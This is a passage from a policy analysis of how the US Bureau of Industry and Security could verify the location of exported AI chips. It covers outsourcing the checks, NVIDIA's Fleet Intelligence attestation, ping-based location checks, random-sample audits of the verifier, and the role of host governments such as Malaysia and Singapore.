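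Timing the servers against one another is a useful defence, though it would weaken if an attacker controlled many of them. Other claims in the paper are too strong. GeoComply describes the chip's key as impossible to extract, whereas Tee and Happel treat extraction by someone with physical access as a realistic danger. GeoComply also says it is physically impossible to make a chip seem closer than it is. That is true only if the key stays in the chip and the verifier assumes the fastest possible signal. The paper includes no field trial, error rate or price.

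GeoComply recommends the Chip Security Act, which would create demand for its product. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has a similar interest. It uses the attestation features of chips such as the H100 to offer data centres proof of where their chips are, which they can show to customers or regulators. If data centres pay for that proof, Lucid has the same conflict of interest as an auditor. These interests don't make either company's technology bad, but BIS should have an independent laboratory attack a product before accepting it.

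GeoComply's best argument is the example of financial sanctions. The Treasury expects banks and cryptocurrency exchanges to know where their users are and recommends that they use geolocation. The companies buy the technology, and the government fines those that serve people in sanctioned places. This shows that a regulator can rely on location checks it does not run. But the government can take away a bank's licence and assets, whereas many buyers of smuggled chips are shell companies that can disappear before they are fined.

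### Whether outsourcing solves the shortage

Supporters of outsourcing argue that supervising work takes far fewer people than doing it. Aarne and Grunewald estimate, "with high uncertainty", that BIS would need three people for two to five months to start an audit programme and six to fourteen people to run it. At their inspection rate, the fleet of two million chips in the earlier example would need 1,680 visits a year, more than all the end-use checks BIS made worldwide in fiscal 2024.

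BIS would need about 75 inspectors to make those visits itself if each visit took two people a week, or about 25 at Aarne and Grunewald's lower cost per visit. If a team of six to fourteen could supervise auditors for a fleet of this size, outsourcing would cut the staff BIS needs by roughly half to nine-tenths.

In the earlier alerts example, about 16 people handled the desk work on 7,300 cases. If a contractor did that work instead, passed one case in ten to BIS, and had one in twenty of its cases repeated by BIS as a check, BIS would spend about 4,400 hours a year at four hours per case, or the time of two to three people.

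Outsourcing reduces the number of staff BIS needs, but mostly in roles for which it could train people fairly quickly. The remaining staff must be able to judge the quality of the outside work, which takes more expertise than following a procedure. One supervisor can check several inspectors, but a team that supervises a verifier needs someone who understands its code, someone who understands the chips and networks, and someone who can manage the contract, however few hours each job takes. It also needs cover for holidays and resignations. BIS has not described any attestation work from which it could draw such a team.

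Aarne and Grunewald reply that BIS has relevant experience from its Validated End-User programme, in which it vets foreign companies, reads their regular reports, arranges visits and can withdraw their approval. That experience would help with the paperwork of accreditation, but less with judging whether an auditor's new method of detecting diversion works.

BIS's record also gives some reason to doubt that it would supervise outside auditors well. *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department audit found regulators were not consistently verifying where controlled exports to China ended up. Outsourcing could help, because auditors might make the visits that BIS missed. But if BIS missed them because nobody was keeping track, it could just as easily fail to notice that an auditor had stopped making them.

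Expertise matters most when BIS wants to change supplier. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy expects that if a contractor defaults, an agency can continue critical work with its own staff, another contractor or both. For a verifier, that depends on technical choices made years earlier. If the chips' firmware accepts nonces only from landmark servers certified by the contractor's key, BIS would have to persuade NVIDIA to write an update, and the owners of two million chips to install it, before it could replace the contractor. If the government instead owned the top key and used it to certify the contractor's key, it could certify a new contractor in an afternoon.

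The contract should also give BIS the internet addresses that the chips contact, a daily copy of the registry in a format that other software can read, and the right to use and change the verifier's code. It should cover several months of overlap between the old and new contractors, because NIST's replacement analysts needed about six months to become fully trained. Paying the contractor for each closed case would encourage it to rush, while paying by the hour would encourage it to take too long. BIS could tie part of the fee to how well the contractor handles test chips that BIS has secretly registered in the wrong place.

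Someone at BIS has to know to ask for these terms before the contract is signed. If the Chip Security Act became law in December 2026, BIS would need that person early in 2027, while it was still writing the rule.

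## Who ends up verifying, and the least a government must do itself

BIS has yet to find that person, but NVIDIA announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. NVIDIA says the software lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits".

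NVIDIA gave no timetable and did not explain how the location checks would work, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has not disclosed any penalties for refusing either. But if the requirement takes effect in 2027, BIS will be writing its rule for a market in which NVIDIA already checks many of the chips.

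### What Fleet Intelligence collects and who sees it

The data centre's operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent reads the chips' temperature, power use, workload and errors, and sends the data to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. The agent cannot change how the chips work.

On NVIDIA's two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the agent also handles attestation. In a technical post from May 2026, NVIDIA says the agent sends the chip's signed evidence to NVIDIA's hosted verifier, which returns a pass or fail to Fleet Intelligence, where the operator can see it. The check runs daily or whenever the operator asks.

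Fleet Intelligence does not offer attestation for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. For those chips it relies on what the agent reports. The agent's code is open source, so a dishonest operator could try to modify it to report 1,000 chips in racks that hold 900.

The May post describes no method for checking location, only a way for operators to group servers enrolled at the same physical or cloud site. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) cites a Reuters report from December 2025 that NVIDIA could estimate which country a chip was in from how long it took to communicate with NVIDIA's servers. This resembles ping-based location verification, but it would be much weaker if the agent answered instead of the chip, because an ordinary computer can run an agent.

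News reports differ on what BIS would get. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, writes that the records feed BIS audits. TechRadar says the software lets NVIDIA itself verify chips during BIS inspections. Bloomberg, in *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* (carried by The Business Times), reports that neoclouds must provide government audits with more information about where their chips are. This is closest to NVIDIA's own wording, in which the customer does the verifying. None of these reports describes a permanent connection that would let BIS view the records at any time.

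Most likely, an operator would show BIS a report on request. The May post says operators can download reports with each chip's current integrity status. It does not mention a signature on these reports, and without one an operator could edit a report before handing it over. BIS could avoid this by asking for access to the programming interface that NVIDIA offers for inventory, reports and alerts. Even then, BIS would see NVIDIA's verdict on each chip but not the evidence behind it.

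### How an optional tool became a requirement

When NVIDIA announced the software in December 2025, customers could choose whether to install it and managed the data themselves. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling, since operators could decline to install it. The software became generally available in May 2026, when NVIDIA (2026) presented it mainly as a way to find faults and idle chips.

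By early November, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official NVIDIA Cloud Partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which cites Bloomberg. Partners get preferred access to NVIDIA's chips, so few companies that depend on those chips would refuse. About three weeks later, NVIDIA extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States. NVIDIA turned an optional tool into a requirement within a year, without any law requiring this.

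The requirement still leaves out many buyers. Tom's Hardware reports that C4ADS, a non-profit research group, found that restricted chips had reached China through routes including research projects and shell companies. A shell company that never claims to be a neocloud would not have to install anything.

It is also unclear how much NVIDIA sees. Jacobs wrote at the launch that NVIDIA could tell if its chips appeared somewhere they were not allowed. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software. Both could be true, since NVIDIA hosts the service but may limit which staff can see customers' data.

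NVIDIA has a legal reason not to examine failed checks too closely, because an alert on its own servers could make it liable by giving it knowledge of a diversion. BIS should therefore require NVIDIA to review them rather than leave that to the company's privacy settings.

The table shows who controls each part of the process under the arrangement NVIDIA has described.

| Part of the process | Who controls it | What BIS can do today |
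|---|---|---|
| Endorsing keys | NVIDIA | Check signatures with NVIDIA's published certificates |
| Setting reference values | NVIDIA | Query NVIDIA's service for them |
| Running the verifier | NVIDIA | Run a separate verifier, if it can get the evidence |
| Seeing raw evidence | NVIDIA, and potentially the operator whose server collects it | Ask the operator for it |
| Repeating a check | The operator, on demand, through NVIDIA's verifier | Ask the operator to repeat it |
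| Acting on a failure | The operator investigates, and NVIDIA can withhold chips or partner status | Investigate and impose penalties, if it learns of the failure |

### Does the shortage of staff make NVIDIA the verifier?

The argument that it does has three premises:

1. Exported chips will have to undergo checks.
2. The government cannot run the checks by the time they become compulsory.
3. Only the chipmaker has a working service.

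If all three are true, NVIDIA becomes the verifier even if nobody decides that it should.

The first is likely but gives the argument little support. The Chip Security Act is close to passing, and NVIDIA's own requirement does not depend on it. But the Act would also let Commerce accept on-site audits or companies' statements, neither of which needs a verifier. NVIDIA would become the verifier only if Commerce chose checks that the chips sign.

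The second premise is true of a full service with landmark servers and staff on call at night. BIS is short of people, and the Act would give it a year. But rechecking evidence someone else has collected is a far smaller job. With an agreement from NVIDIA, an engineer or two could run NVIDIA's local verifier on an ordinary server and process each day's evidence overnight. If the server broke on a Friday, they could repair it on Monday without disrupting any data centre.

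The third premise is false as stated, because NVIDIA is not the only possible verifier. Intel (2026) already offers attestation for NVIDIA's H100 and B200 chips, and companies such as GeoComply and Lucid Computing want to sell location checks. These services still rely on NVIDIA's endorsements, and none is known to be installed on a number of chips comparable to Fleet Intelligence's 100,000. A rival would have to persuade operators to install its software, and precise timing would require new firmware from NVIDIA. NVIDIA therefore has a long head start, and a short deadline would favour it.

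One objection to this argument is that a law can require disclosure of the raw evidence, and anyone with NVIDIA's certificates can then check the signatures. The objection is right about signatures, because NVIDIA could not make an invalid one look valid to a competent outsider.

But a verifier does more than check the signature. The test of whether the report is recent depends on who chose the nonce, and the firmware and revocation tests need data from NVIDIA.

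Location is harder to recheck because the evidence is how quickly the chip replied. If NVIDIA's server records that a chip in Penang answered within 5 milliseconds, BIS can confirm that the chip signed the reply but must trust NVIDIA's timing. The only independent test is to time the chip again from another server.

The reply is stronger on the legal side, because BIS may not need the Act to demand evidence. BIS can attach conditions to the licences that its November rule requires for Malaysia and four other countries, and could use them to make buyers there submit raw evidence every day. Some companies would probably agree readily. A vice president at International Computer Concepts, an American NVIDIA partner with a hub in Malaysia, said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU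 Smuggling*).

Relying on NVIDIA would matter less if the company were likely to report against its own interests. It has some reason to be truthful, since lying to BIS is a crime, NVIDIA has far more to lose than a shell company does, and many of its engineers would know if it falsified results on a large scale. The greater danger is that it would be lenient, for example by accepting a big customer's explanation for missing chips too quickly.

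NVIDIA's public statements inspire little confidence on that point. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the company's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that the United States and Singapore are investigating over suspected chip diversion. According to Tom's Hardware, he said NVIDIA had "studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one". Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and NVIDIA's count may have been accurate, but nobody outside NVIDIA can repeat it. A June 2026 letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website contrasts Huang's claim that there is "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" with recent indictments for smuggling.

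### What the government would have to do itself

A government can let NVIDIA run the daily service and still verify the results, but it would need to receive the raw evidence, repeat a random sample of the checks, run some landmark servers, approve changes to reference values, and decide what happens after an alert.

**Receiving the evidence.** Each server would send its chips' signed reports to BIS and NVIDIA at the same time, so that changes to NVIDIA's copy could not affect what BIS received. According to its documentation (NVIDIA, April 2026), the agent can already save its monitoring data to local files or send it to servers other than NVIDIA's. It is unclear from the documentation whether the agent can do the same with raw attestation evidence, but the licence lets anyone modify the code, so BIS or a contractor could add the feature if needed.

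Storing the evidence would be cheap. Assuming each report and its certificates take up 10 kilobytes, two million chips would produce 20 gigabytes a day, and a year's worth would fit on a single large hard drive.

To show that the reports were recent, BIS could publish an unpredictable number every day and require each chip to use it in its nonce. A chip could not have signed a report containing Tuesday's number before Tuesday. NIST has long run an experimental service that publishes random numbers, so the government would not have to develop such a service from scratch.

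BIS could recheck every signature with a few ordinary servers. It would need random samples only for checks that take more work, such as sending a chip a new nonce and timing the reply, reviewing how NVIDIA closed a case, or having someone visit the rack.

**Running landmark servers.** BIS would need only enough servers to test NVIDIA's timings in the places that matter most. One in Singapore could cover much of Southeast Asia's data centre industry. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away, so a chip in Johor, just across the strait from Singapore, could prove that it was not in China by replying within 18 milliseconds:

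200 km/ms × (18 ms ÷ 2) = 1,800 km

That limit is generous for a signal that travels only a few dozen kilometres, but it also has to cover the time the chip takes to sign. If NVIDIA's server reported 4 milliseconds for the chip and BIS's server never got a reply in under 40, the difference would need an explanation.

At the per-server costs implied by Avellar and Grunewald's range, ten servers would cost between $50,000 and $3.2 million a year. Chips must also accept nonces from BIS's servers, not only NVIDIA's, which is harder to arrange. Only NVIDIA can add that to the firmware, so BIS would have to require it in the rule.

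NVIDIA would still produce the reference values, but the government would have to approve each new set before the verifier could use it for export checks. A laboratory would install each new firmware version on its own chips, confirm that the measurements matched, and repeat the location test. For an urgent security fix, the government could give temporary approval on the day of release and the laboratory would test it afterwards, so that honest owners could install the fix without failing their checks.

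A laboratory could easily miss a well-hidden flaw. But approval would stop NVIDIA from quietly changing how chips answer the landmark servers. If the government published every approved set, NVIDIA also could not give one customer special firmware that passed the check but behaved differently.

**Deciding on alerts.** BIS would set the grace period, receive every alert when NVIDIA did, and decide which explanations were good enough to close a case. Contractors or accredited auditors could do most of the work between the alert and that decision. If NVIDIA instead investigated first and passed on only the cases it found suspicious, BIS would be relying on a company to investigate its own customers.

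This minimum role might take about six engineers and three people to decide cases. That is a guess based on the tasks, which would need two engineers for the verifier, two for the landmark servers and two to test firmware, plus the two to three people who handled casework in the earlier outsourcing example. At $308,000 for each engineer, the amount in BIS's budget request, and $200,000 for each of the others, the staff would cost about $2.4 million a year. The firmware engineers could work at a national laboratory, but BIS would need to be able to call on the other four engineers every week.

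### How much a random sample can catch

Suppose NVIDIA's verifier gives a pass to 1% of chips that should fail, whether through error or leniency. BIS picks chips at random and repeats the check on each. The chance that it misses every false pass shrinks with each check, and after 299 checks it is just under 5%:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 95%

The number of checks BIS would need barely depends on the size of the fleet. It would need 299 for either 100,000 or two million chips, or about one every five minutes if spread over a day.

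Rarer misreporting takes many more checks to catch:

| Share of chips misreported | In a fleet of two million | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200,000 chips | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 20,000 chips | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,000 chips | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 200 chips | 29,956 | 46,050 |

A single batch of 299 checks is therefore likely to catch a verifier that is careless everywhere, but it would probably miss one that protects a single customer. If NVIDIA wrongly passed 200 chips in Johor, the batch would have only a 3% chance of including one. Checking a new random batch every day would raise that chance to 95% after a little over three months, if the false passes continued. BIS could detect them sooner by taking extra samples from new buyers and high-risk countries.

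A mismatch does not prove that NVIDIA misreported anything. If 0.1% of checks fail for innocent reasons, as in the earlier example, BIS would see about one such failure every three days in its own samples. Each would need a second attempt and then a phone call.

The calculation also assumes that BIS chooses the chips. If NVIDIA picked the reports, or filtered the list before BIS chose from it at random, NVIDIA could leave out every false pass. BIS would then find none, even if it asked for 299,000 reports instead of 299.

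NVIDIA's software might filter out chips for honest reasons, such as incomplete records or an owner marking them as under repair, but those are the chips most likely to be missing. Suppose 20,000 of two million chips have false passes and the filter removes 18,000 of them. About 0.1% of the chips left on the list would then have false passes, and 299 checks would find at least one only about 26% of the time.

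BIS would therefore need its own list of chips, built from export licences, customs filings and buyers' declarations as well as NVIDIA's sales records. It should count any chip without evidence as a failure, and look for two entries that use the same key, since a genuine chip could otherwise be used to produce evidence for a missing one. NVIDIA should also have to submit a digital fingerprint of the full day's results before BIS draws its sample. If NVIDIA then changed the result for a chip in the sample, the fingerprint would no longer match.

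Even a perfect sample tests only whether the verifier did its checks properly. A decoy computer with an extracted key would pass BIS's check just as it passed NVIDIA's, so BIS would still need to visit some of the racks.

### Governments without a chipmaker

Singapore and Malaysia host many of the chips that BIS worries about. Neither has a company like NVIDIA to regulate, but their officials can enter the buildings where the chips are kept.

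They also have their own reasons to check. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export or tranship advanced AI chips of American origin. NVIDIA has since stopped shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand because of BIS's new rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. A government that could show its chips had stayed put would have a better case for restarting shipments.

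Without help from NVIDIA or BIS, Malaysia could require data centres to declare their chips, send inspectors to count them, and compare the count with electricity records. Tom's Hardware reports that a Malaysian landlord ended Megaspeed's contract in April and reallocated 68.4 megawatts of capacity. That is enough to run about 49,000 chips, assuming each draws 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. Inspectors could quickly detect a hall full of dummy servers from the electricity meter, because dummies use little or no power, but ordinary changes in workload would hide the absence of 200 chips out of 49,000.

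Malaysia's inspectors could also check attestations without asking Washington, and the sampling calculation would work as well for them as for BIS. But Malaysia would depend on NVIDIA for the reference values and for news of revoked keys, and unlike BIS, it could not make NVIDIA supply them.

A host government would depend on NVIDIA even more for location checks over the internet. It would need the same fast-replying firmware as BIS, and NVIDIA would have to let the chips accept the government's landmark servers. Timing an ordinary attestation request would not work, because the time the chip spent preparing the report would count as travel time. If the whole exchange took half a second, the chip could be up to 50,000 km away, which is more than the Earth's circumference.

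Landmark servers would also be no use for determining whether a chip is in Singapore or Malaysia. Central Singapore is about 20 km from Johor Bahru, so a chip would have to sign and return its reply within about 0.2 milliseconds to prove which country it was in. The two governments could instead share landmark servers to check that a chip was still in the region, and use customs records and inspections to check for chips moved between the two countries.

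The largest gap is in the sales records. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged NVIDIA to disclose which companies buy its chips. It also reports that the server maker Gigabyte confirmed that servers found in a Shanghai data centre originally went to an unnamed Malaysian customer. An inspector who did not know of this customer would have had no reason to visit it. Malaysia could identify some buyers from import declarations, but those may name a freight company or a reseller instead of the final owner.

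Singapore and Malaysia also earn money from data centres, so BIS might suspect them, like NVIDIA, of leniency. A joint arrangement could address this concern. The host government would inspect the sites and trace the owners through its company registers, while BIS would supply the licence records and the list of keys. BIS could then check the host's results against a random sample of chips, as long as the host let BIS choose the sample.
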